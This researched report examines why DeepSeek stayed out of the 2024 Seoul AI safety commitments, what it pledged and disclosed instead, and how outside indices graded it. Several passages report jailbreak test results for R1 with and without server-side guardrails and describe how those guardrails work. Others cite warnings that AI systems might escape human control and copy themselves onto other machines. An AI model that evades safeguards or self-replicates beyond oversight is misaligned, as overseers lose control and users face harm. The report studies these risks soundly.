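# DeepSeek's absence from the Seoul AI safety commitments and its lack of a safety framework until December 2026

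## The Seoul commitments of May 2024 and DeepSeek's absence from them

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, artificial intelligence (AI) companies announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about severe risks. DeepSeek, an AI developer based in Hangzhou, China, has not signed them. It did not publish its first policy on such risks until 3 December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

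Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments for short, at the summit, and four more joined shortly before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. DeepSeek was in neither group. In June 2026, the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), still gave 7 February 2025 as the date of its last update.

### What the signatories promised

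The governments of the UK and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit, the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They mainly wanted each company to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. In a safety framework, a company says how it will measure severe risks from its models, which risks it will not accept, and what it will do to avoid them.

The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments. They apply only to "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.

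A signatory first assesses risk across a model's whole life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It considers what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safety measures work against foreseeable misuse. Where appropriate, it also considers the results of evaluations by outside evaluators and its home government.

A signatory then sets thresholds, or red lines, at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless the company reduces it. Companies may define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which a model is used, as long as someone could check whether a model has crossed them. They also promise to explain how they chose their thresholds, to give specific examples of intolerable situations, and to take advice from trusted parties, which can include their home government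 (for DeepSeek, this would have been the Chinese government).

The company then sets out measures for keeping risk below the thresholds, such as changing how a model behaves or securing unreleased weights (the trained parameters that make up a model). Finally, it sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. It may continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the residual risk, which remains after safety measures, would stay below the threshold. If no measure can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

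Signatories also commit to keep improving their methods, assign staff and resources to the work, report publicly on how they are carrying it out, and explain how outsiders are involved. They may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

Each company sets its own thresholds, which is a weakness because a company could set them so high that no model would ever reach them. On the summit's second day, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work towards shared thresholds, as the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) recorded, but China was not among them.

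The commitments are also voluntary, which some observers had criticised, according to Freshfields. Even a supporter, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said on the day that regulation would have to accompany them. The commitments apply only to the companies that signed, so DeepSeek broke no promise by publishing nothing. Any complaint about its silence has to rest on what a developer of powerful models ought to do, whether or not it has signed anything.

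Later summits have not produced stronger commitments. In New Delhi in February 2026, AI developers made new commitments on sharing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, called this a retreat from Seoul.

### Who signed

Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Six others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada and Mistral AI from France. Zhipu.ai was the only one of the sixteen from mainland China.

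The hosts said in a UK government press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, that the sixteen companies represented "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". This overstated how well the group represented China. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, saw the near-absence of Chinese firms as a substantial limitation of the commitments (Singer 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*).

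On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the signatories, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). That brought the total to twenty, including three Chinese companies.

Signing did not reliably lead companies to publish a framework. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, showed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories had published nothing of the kind. The record of the Chinese signatories gives little reason to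 think DeepSeek would have published a framework any sooner if it had signed, although it would then have broken a commitment by missing the February 2025 deadline.

### DeepSeek in May 2024

DeepSeek was ten months old when the companies signed in Seoul. Company records in Exovera's *DeepSeek (深度求索)* (2025) show that it was founded in July 2023 and had registered capital of 10 million yuan the following month, a small sum for a business that trains large AI models. Few people outside China had heard of it. In January 2025, Singer introduced it to expert readers as "previously little-known".

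DeepSeek released its models as open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines or alter it, outside DeepSeek's control. This practice is central to how DeepSeek presents itself, as a research team "adhering to an open-source approach".

Whether DeepSeek counted as a frontier developer in May 2024 is debatable, since the Seoul definition depends on matching the best models of the time. There was much less doubt by January 2025. DeepSeek had released a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1 on a range of tests, though OpenAI had by then announced a stronger successor.

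### Why DeepSeek did not sign

Neither DeepSeek nor the two host governments appear to have explained publicly why the company is not a signatory. Singer reports that the people who drew up the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but does not name the companies. DeepSeek may have turned down an approach or never received one. The explanations that follow are all inferences, and the best available way to test them is to compare DeepSeek with the companies that signed.

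| Developer | Country | Signed the Seoul commitments | Safety framework on METR's list, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | China | May 2024 | No |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | No |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | No |
| Meta | United States | May 2024 | Yes |
| Mistral | France | May 2024 | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | No |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No |

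The simplest explanation is that the hosts overlooked a small and obscure company. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, Seoul used the same invitation list as Bletchley. Neither DeepSeek nor MiniMax is among the companies on the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* list of confirmed Bletchley attendees. This suggests that DeepSeek may not have been invited, but a company could also have been invited and not attended. Nor did attendance at Bletchley determine who signed in Seoul, since Alibaba attended but did not sign, and G42 signed without having attended.

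Obscurity cannot explain why DeepSeek was still absent from the commitments in early 2025. By the end of January its chatbot had helped to send Nvidia's share price down sharply, and China's premier, Li Qiang, had invited its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report. Singer was publicly describing the Paris summit as a chance for more Chinese companies to sign. Ten days later MiniMax and 01.AI were on the list, but DeepSeek, by then far more famous than either, was not. DeepSeek also did not sign the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that ten companies signed in November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google and Meta stayed out too, so little can be concluded from DeepSeek's absence there.

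A preference for domestic pledges does not seem to explain DeepSeek's absence from the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek did sign a Chinese industry pledge in December 2024, but that was seven months after Seoul, so the pledge was not available as an alternative in May. Companies could also sign both, as Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI did, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. Zhipu's chief executive even drew attention to the Seoul commitment at a Beijing conference in June 2024, according to Concordia AI's annual review, *AI Safety in China*. DeepSeek was also absent when Chinese companies renewed the domestic pledge in July 2025, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described as conspicuous. If DeepSeek had a settled preference for domestic pledges, it would presumably have signed again.

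A narrower version of this argument holds up better. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines and the Chinese pledge does not. Singer suggests that red lines could look too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after a crackdown on technology companies during the Covid years had left lasting worries about overregulation. Singer offers this to explain why the two documents differ, and makes no claim about DeepSeek's own decision. Three Chinese companies did accept red lines on paper, but none had published a framework containing any by December 2025, so any reluctance showed more in their publications than in their decisions to sign.

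Open weights raise a different, technical difficulty. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add guardrails, safety filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. It can tighten them after an incident or withdraw the model altogether. Downloaded weights do not come with these guardrails, as Liu (2026) points out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, and the developer has less control over later use once the weights are out. Under the Seoul commitments, a developer of open weights would therefore have to judge the residual risk before release, without counting on its filters and with no practical way to take the model back. A promise not to deploy a model above the threshold restricts such a company more than it restricts a rival that sells access to a hosted model.

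Open weights create a real difficulty for signatories, but they are a weak reason for refusing to sign. Other open-weight developers signed. Meta did so weeks after releasing Llama 3, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, defended wide access to the technology in the UK government press release. In the same release, the Technology Innovation Institute repeated its commitment to open-sourcing its language models. Mistral also signed, and 01.AI, which MLex describes as a specialist in open-source models, signed later. The commitments do not forbid releasing weights, and the security controls they mention are for unreleased weights. Meta later published a framework, which shows that an open-weight developer could write one. DeepSeek's own policy of December 2026 keeps open weights and sets conditions for withholding them.

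Finally, DeepSeek may not have wanted to discuss severe risks in public. Experts cited by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, say that the Chinese authorities' watchfulness about AI threats leads companies to keep risk information to themselves, for fear of damaging market confidence. On this account, American companies have an incentive to publish because risk reports help them raise money. Seoul mainly required publication, so this would give a Chinese developer a reason not to sign, and it is consistent with the silence of the three that did. But it does not fit every Chinese developer. According to AI Frontiers, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a detailed risk management framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. It also does not explain why Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised to publish while DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek's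 youth and low profile may be enough to explain its absence in May 2024, but there is no good public explanation for its absence in February 2025, when the list reopened and the company was famous.

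## What DeepSeek signed and disclosed instead, December 2024 to 2025

On 24 December 2024, before the Seoul list reopened in February 2025, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of safety promises, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺). In 2025 DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of its R1 model, and it reportedly also tested for severe risks without publishing the results.

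### The Chinese pledge of December 2024

The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, launched the pledge together with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The pledge is voluntary and unenforced, but the ministry's backing gives it some weight. Singer points out that AIIA working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs an AIIA document may therefore be agreeing to an early version of its future legal duties.

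The English text, archived as the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", another translation of its Chinese name. Signatories make six commitments. They promise to appoint a leader and a specialist team for AI safety, and to manage risk throughout a model's development and use. They also promise to red-team each model before releasing or updating it, which means having experts attack it to find failures. They commit to protecting training data and users' data, and to testing their infrastructure for security holes. They agree to disclose how they govern safety and to tell the public about each model's capabilities, limits and risks. The last commitment is to research newer dangers, including "uncontrollable elements" in robots and in AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

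Much of this matches the Seoul commitments. Singer finds the wording identical in places and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. Both cover red-teaming, transparency and internal responsibility for safety. The Chinese signatories promise more on data and infrastructure, and they also promise to adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". That promise is directly relevant to DeepSeek, though under the pledge each company decides what is appropriate.

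DeepSeek's signature on the Chinese pledge was no substitute for signing in Seoul, because the two documents differ on thresholds. Chinese signatories promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", which a strict company could treat as red lines. But the pledge does not specify what a baseline is, require companies to publish one or set any consequence for a model that falls short of it. Signatories also do not promise to hold back a dangerous model. For large models, the testing commitment gives priority to general abilities such as reasoning and to performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep all six promises and still release a model with dangerous abilities, as long as it had tested the model and described the risks.

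According to Concordia AI, CAICT followed up on the pledge by asking signatories to send details by 15 March 2025 of how they were carrying it out, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as examples. As a signatory, DeepSeek would have been referred to those examples.

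### Whether DeepSeek reported on its compliance

The public evidence on this is thin and disputed. In October 2025, AI Frontiers counted DeepSeek among the companies missing from a second round of commitments that July. A reader commented beneath the article that this was highly misleading. The reader wrote that the July document was a plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet, and that DeepSeek and other large firms had disclosed that month how they were implementing the original pledge. The comment links to a page on CAICT's website.

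The July document gives the comment some support. Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity site, republished the text with CAICT's announcement. Members of the China AI Safety and Development Association issued the document, and the association's founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. The announcement lists no company signatories, and CAICT describes disclosure and testing with signatory companies as the next step. DeepSeek's absence in July may therefore be weaker evidence than AI Frontiers suggested that the company had lost interest in domestic pledges.

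DeepSeek may well have reported on its compliance, but such a report would still have covered teams, tests and procedures, because the pledge had no published thresholds to report against. The July version added a commitment to international cooperation and a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings, but it kept the undefined baselines and still included no promise to withhold a model.

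### The safety evaluation of R1

DeepSeek's most detailed safety disclosure of 2025 was a report in the supplementary material of a paper mostly about training a model to reason. *Nature* published the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), on 17 September, almost eight months after DeepSeek released the R1 weights. A longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also includes the safety report.

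They tested R1 with and without the guardrails that DeepSeek runs on its own servers. The guardrails first compare each user's message with a list of risky keywords. If there is a match, another DeepSeek model, V3, checks the exchange against eleven safety standards, and the system can then retract the answer.

The researchers compared R1 with V3 and four models from other companies on six public safety benchmarks. They also wrote their own test of 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers in more than 95% of sampled cases. For the last test, the researchers combined these questions with 2,232 jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to bypass a model's safety training.

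| Model | Average on six public benchmarks (higher is safer) | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 94.6% | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 93.6% | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 92.2% | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 95.3% | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with guardrails | 96.3% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without guardrails | 91.5% | 17.6% | 36.4% |
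| DeepSeek-R1 with guardrails | 95.0% | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 without guardrails | 85.9% | 25.2% | 85.9% |

With its guardrails on, R1 compares well with the other models, but it refuses 27% of plain questions and 87% of jailbreaks. The figures for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies run, so this is the right comparison for people using DeepSeek's own chatbot. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model in the bottom row.

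The lower benchmark average in that row comes entirely from HarmBench, on which R1 scored 35% without guardrails. The researchers trace that low score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so the average is less worrying than it looks. The jailbreak result is much more serious, because R1 without guardrails gave unsafe answers to 86% of the jailbreak prompts, nearly three times the rate for GPT-4o.

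Guo and colleagues conclude that open-weight models have worse jailbreak problems than closed ones because copies that people run themselves lack guardrails. Their figures only partly support this. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 also has open weights, yet it resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-4o, and V3 without guardrails did only somewhat worse. Open weights did not cause R1's weakness, though they meant that everyone who downloaded the model got it. The researchers also judge R1 without guardrails to be moderately safe overall and comparable to GPT-4o. That holds for plain questions and for a further test in fifty languages, where R1 scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%, but not for jailbreaks.

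The researchers warn that a jailbroken R1 might produce plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability would make such plans more workable. Further training by outsiders could also remove its safety protections, a risk that none of the reported tests measured. The researchers advise developers who build services on R1 to add similar guardrails, which is sensible for a business but would not stop someone who wants the harmful answers. DeepSeek's later models seem to have improved. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, with gaps remaining.

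### Why the evaluation was not a framework

The R1 tests measured how often the model would give a harmful answer, not how much the answer would help someone do harm. A model that refuses to discuss dangerous pathogens could get the same score as one that knows nothing useful about them, although only the first becomes dangerous once somebody jailbreaks it. Safety frameworks usually depend on measuring dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by itself or help a novice make a biological weapon.

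A framework also has to come before the release decision, because it commits the company in advance to how it will respond to a bad result from models it has not built yet. DeepSeek's paper describes one model that was already public. At least part of the comparison dates from after the release, since the researchers took most of their benchmark scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025. DeepSeek had not named a score that would have stopped it from releasing R1, and it did not set release conditions for future models until its December 2026 policy, described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

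DeepSeek also published a more general, undated account of how its models work and how it trains them. It says it first trains on public and licensed data, after filtering out material such as hate speech and pornography. It then trains on questions and answers, a small portion of which may be based on what users type, and adds special safety data to align the model with human values. The company says it has internal risk management, assesses the safety of its models and red-teams them, but it gives no methods or results. Its list of misuse concerns covers privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination, but not weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI.

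Even DeepSeek's account of its training leaves a lot out. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, gave the company no points on its first ten questions, which cover where the training data came from and who produced it. DeepSeek did earn points for explaining why it uses AI-generated data and how it filters the data it collects.

### The reported frontier-risk evaluations

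DeepSeek may have done more safety work than it published. In the second half of 2025, the *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, also called systemic risks. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, a DIGITIMES summary of the report, describes an internal assessment of risks to public safety and social stability. The scope and dates of the tests are not public, and DeepSeek could not be reached for comment.

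The report is plausible, since DeepSeek says it assesses and red-teams its models. If it is right, DeepSeek fell short in 2025 more on disclosure than on testing. But outsiders cannot give the company much credit for tests they know nothing about. An evaluation of "social stability", for example, could cover biological weapons or politically sensitive speech.

Experts attributed Chinese companies' general silence on risk to official caution in Beijing and the lack of a fundraising motive, and both reasons would apply to these results too. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, contrasted Chinese companies with OpenAI and Anthropic, which regularly publish risk assessments. Chang and Hsiao add that a Chinese company whose model looks risky may struggle to win acceptance from regulators and investors.

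These reasons probably explain some of the silence, but DeepSeek did not hide every unflattering result. It reported in *Nature* that its best-known model gave unsafe answers to most jailbreaks. Its silence about frontier risks also protected its reputation less than it might have, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory had already published research on those risks that covered versions of V3 and R1. The laboratory warned in that research that AI systems might copy themselves onto other machines without human oversight. Caution about the authorities fits this pattern best if DeepSeek considered frontier risks a more delicate subject than ordinary harmful content, but there is no public evidence on whether it did.

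### Whether state rules made a framework unnecessary

Another defense of DeepSeek is that it had less reason to make promises to the public because it already had to satisfy a state regulator. Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. On this view, a voluntary framework filled a bigger gap in the United States, where developers needed no such clearance from the federal government.

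These rules, however, dealt mainly with content and registration. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to someone abroad who downloads the weights. DeepSeek's guardrails give some idea of the priorities of a company working under such rules. Their eleven standards forbid help with weapons and hacking, but they also require answers to comply with local policies, and forbid predictions of alarming public events and advice on getting around network restrictions. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

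Chinese officials addressed severe risks mostly through plans and guidance. The national cybersecurity standards committee proposed standards on loss of control in January 2025, according to Concordia AI. A committee under the industry ministry drew up its own plans that March and expected the work to take two to three years, which would mean finishing in 2027 or 2028. Later in 2025, according to Chang and Hsiao, the Cyberspace Administration updated its AI safety guidance to warn that AI might escape human control and seek resources to copy itself.

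Binding law changed slightly when the amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its article on AI calls for stronger risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, but it sets no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and does not require developers to publish a framework, so the objection still stands. CAICT also seems to have seen a gap. It wrote in the preface to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance dated the same month, that traditional management methods were hard to adapt to AI and that industry urgently needed a comprehensive framework for action.

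## How outside raters graded DeepSeek, July 2025 to July 2026

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. An expert panel gave DeepSeek an F in the summer edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a D in the winter edition (2025) and another F in the July edition (2026). All three grades came before DeepSeek's policy of December 2026.

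The grades are good evidence of how little DeepSeek published about safety but weaker evidence of how it behaved, because much of the difference in grades between editions seems to have come from changes in the tests and in how reviewers marked missing information.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute's staff first collect evidence from safety benchmarks and public documents, such as research papers, company policies, news reports and model cards (the technical reports that developers release with their models). They also send each company a survey of 34 or 35 questions on things companies rarely publish, including whistleblowing policies, outside testing and how staff use new models internally. DeepSeek answered none of the three surveys. Zhipu, which the later editions call Z.ai, answered all three.

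Staff then sort the evidence into six domains:

- Risk Assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, by the company or by outsiders.
- Current Harms covers benchmark results, watermarking and users' privacy.
- Safety Frameworks covers the kind of document that the Seoul signatories promised to publish.
- Existential Safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
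- Governance and Accountability covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing covers openness about models, incidents and risks, including voluntary commitments.

Each reviewer reads the evidence in the domains they know best, decides how much each piece should count, and gives every company a letter grade in each domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' marks to get a domain score. The average of the six domain scores gives the overall grade. The institute keeps individual reviewers' marks confidential.

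Because the six domains have equal weight, a safety framework directly affects only a sixth of the overall grade. Anthropic's B- for its framework was the best in that domain in July 2026. If DeepSeek had matched it and changed nothing else, its overall grade would have risen from an F to a D-. A framework would probably have helped in other domains too, since the leading companies publish the tests that go with their frameworks.

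### DeepSeek's results

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Rank | Last of seven | Seventh of eight | Eighth of nine |
| Risk Assessment | F (0) | D (1.00) | F |
| Current Harms | D- (0.85) | D+ (1.67) | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | F (0) | F (0.55) | F |
| Existential Safety | F (0) | F (0) | F |
| Governance and Accountability | D+ (1.35) | D (1.14) | F |
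| Information Sharing | F (0) | C- (1.74) | D- |

DeepSeek ranked near the bottom of a group that the reviewers considered inadequate. No company has scored above a C+ overall in any of these editions. In December 2025, DeepSeek finished 0.04 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. In July 2026, only the French developer Mistral scored lower, with 0.33. The domain findings for July 2026 give only letter grades.

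Mistral and xAI had both signed the Seoul commitments. xAI too received an F that month, even though it had published a framework, so signing was a poor predictor of a company's grade.

DeepSeek got an F for Safety Frameworks each time because it had no framework. Its score in that domain rose slightly in December 2025, to 0.55, the same as Alibaba, which also had no framework. The Future of Life Institute later explained that companies without a framework had gained marks there only for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". DeepSeek's marks presumably came from signing the Chinese pledge of December 2024.

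### Why the grade rose in December 2025

Information Sharing, Risk Assessment and Current Harms account for 3.56 of the 4.11 points that DeepSeek gained across the domains, before subtracting the 0.21 it lost in governance. The evidence suggests that DeepSeek's own conduct changed only modestly.

DeepSeek gained most in Information Sharing, even though it still kept its system prompts (the standing instructions that steer a chatbot) secret and had published no detailed account of how its models should behave. The institute had also just added the Seoul commitments to this domain, and recorded DeepSeek as "Not Signed". DeepSeek still had its best result in this edition, the first to count its absence from Seoul.

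Reviewers had some reasons to raise DeepSeek's grade. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company had contributed to national AI safety standards, and its employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks. The reviewers also gave weight to Chinese rules that require companies to report incidents to the authorities. DeepSeek's entry on incident reporting describes those rules but mentions no voluntary steps by the company.

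The improvement in Risk Assessment is harder to explain. The institute looked at R1 in both editions of 2025. In December its evidence sheet had "Not Mentioned" against DeepSeek for all six indicators:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- methods for drawing out a model's full abilities
- trials of whether a model helps people cause harm
- independent review of the company's tests
- outside testing before release
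- rewards for people who report safety flaws

The safety evaluation in *Nature* was already public, but it measured harmful answers rather than dangerous capabilities, which may be why it did not count here.

The grading scale reserves a D for "fragmented assessments" and an F for "no credible assessment". On the evidence in the sheet, DeepSeek should have received another F. Alibaba, whose sheet was just as empty, also scored exactly 1.00. Since July, the institute had added an explanation of Chinese regulation to the evidence, and two new reviewers had joined the panel, including Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Either change could have made the panel more lenient towards companies that disclosed nothing. But the explanation gave little reason for leniency in this domain, since it said no binding national rule in China explicitly addressed frontier risks.

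In Current Harms, the July edition included two tests of how well models resist attack, one from a challenge run with the UK's AI Security Institute and one from the technology company Cisco. Reviewers singled out DeepSeek for its high failure rates under attack, and the Future of Life Institute urged it to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before its next release. By December the institute had dropped both tests because it could not repeat them on newer models, and had replaced them with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit.

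| Benchmark, December 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is safer) | 0.87 | 0.98 (GPT-5) | 0.84 (Grok-4) |
| HELM AIR (higher is safer) | 0.48 | 0.93 (GPT-5) | 0.40 (Grok-4) |
| TrustLLM (higher is safer) | 0.62 | 0.64 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.60 (GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Center for AI Safety average (lower is safer) | 62.9 | 38.8 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 71.3 (Qwen3-Max) |

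R1 came second from bottom on both of Stanford University's HELM benchmarks. On HELM AIR, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break emerging regulations and company policies, it refused only about half. It did better on the other two benchmarks, TrustLLM and a new set from the Center for AI Safety. But the eight models' TrustLLM scores barely differed, and GPT-5 came joint last even though it led both HELM benchmarks. On the Center for AI Safety set, R1 got the worst possible score for refusing hazardous questions about viruses, as did the models from Google, Meta, Zhipu and Alibaba.

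Chinese law also helped in this domain, because reviewers commended Chinese companies for following a binding national standard that requires them to label AI-generated content. The July reviewers welcomed DeepSeek's open weights because they let people run the model privately, but criticised DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu because anyone with the weights can remove the safety training.

The small drop in governance may also reflect a change in the index. In July 2025 that domain included lobbying, and reviewers marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing AI safety laws. DeepSeek scored higher than Google DeepMind and Meta in governance that month. By December the institute had moved policy work to Information Sharing, so any benefit to DeepSeek from not opposing such laws would have counted there instead.

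### Why it fell again in July 2026

DeepSeek's grades fell in four domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. It had released a new model, V4, but the Future of Life Institute found no published tests of whether V4 could help with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The institute reported that DeepSeek and the other lowest-graded companies offered "little to no substance to assess".

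DeepSeek had nothing to show in December either, but the panel gave it a D then. Alibaba also fell from a D to an F in Risk Assessment, and Zhipu fell from a D+ to an F. In governance, DeepSeek and Zhipu both fell from a D to an F. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" in that category, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies.

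The drop more likely came from reviewers becoming stricter about missing evidence, which hurt the least open companies most, than from harsher grading of every company. Anthropic's overall score moved by 0.01 and OpenAI's by 0.03, and Meta's rose. The panel had also changed again, with two members leaving and one joining, so different reviewers may account for part of the drop.

Some of the fall was specific to DeepSeek. Its overall score dropped by 0.55, compared with 0.24 for Zhipu and 0.11 for Alibaba. Reviewers noted that DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse than other companies on the safety benchmarks, while Alibaba did better than the reviewers expected. Zhipu and Alibaba also got some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

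The institute had added two indicators to Current Harms, on serious incidents and on military use. It recorded American allegations that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba had supported the Chinese military, and noted public denials from Zhipu and Alibaba but not from DeepSeek. The allegations probably had little effect on the grade, since reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic.

The institute had also nearly dropped DeepSeek from the index. When it chose its companies in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable. The institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment in advanced research, and V4 came out after that decision. Whether DeepSeek's models were at the frontier affects how much to expect of the company, because the Seoul commitments applied only to frontier models.

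### Framework scores and general transparency

SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, developed the indicators that the institute uses for safety frameworks. It does not appear to have scored DeepSeek. In its study of published frameworks, dated December 2025 and revised in March 2026, scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. DeepSeek has no score in that study because it had no framework to assess.

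The institute's panel gave DeepSeek an F for having no framework, while SaferAI left it out of its ratings for the same reason. Publishing a framework proves little about a company, since even the best one SaferAI rated earned only about a third of the available marks.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 measures how much companies disclose about their models in general. DeepSeek scored better on how it handles training data than on where the data came from, and its marks show that it was reticent about subjects other than severe risks too.

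### What the grades measure

The main objection to the AI Safety Index is that it grades companies more on what they publish than on what they do, which favours countries where companies are used to writing their own public rules. The Future of Life Institute accepted much of this in July 2025. It called its method "rather Western-centric" and warned that this might lower the scores of Zhipu and DeepSeek. It wrote that self-governance and information sharing are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that companies already subject to Chinese rules on generative AI have less reason to regulate themselves. It also said its staff might have misjudged documents in other languages.

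The institute also acknowledged that it could not easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators used since December 2025 concern the institute's own projects, and a company could do careful safety work and still do badly on both. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey. The other records whether it endorsed the institute's call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

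These criticisms are fair, but regional bias cannot explain all of DeepSeek's results. The institute kept its explanation of Chinese regulation in the 2026 edition, and DeepSeek's grade still fell. The institute concluded that DeepSeek's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment", meaning that the company had shown little leadership of its own. If so, Chinese law was raising DeepSeek's grade. Mistral, a European company, scored lower than DeepSeek.

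Zhipu is the most useful comparison, because it works under the same national rules and scored higher than DeepSeek in all three editions. In its survey response of late 2025, Zhipu said that outside evaluators could publish their findings without its approval once a model was released, and that it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours. Chinese corporate culture did not prevent it from answering such questions. Its answers were not wholly reliable, though, because it also reported having published a safety framework that the Future of Life Institute could not find online.

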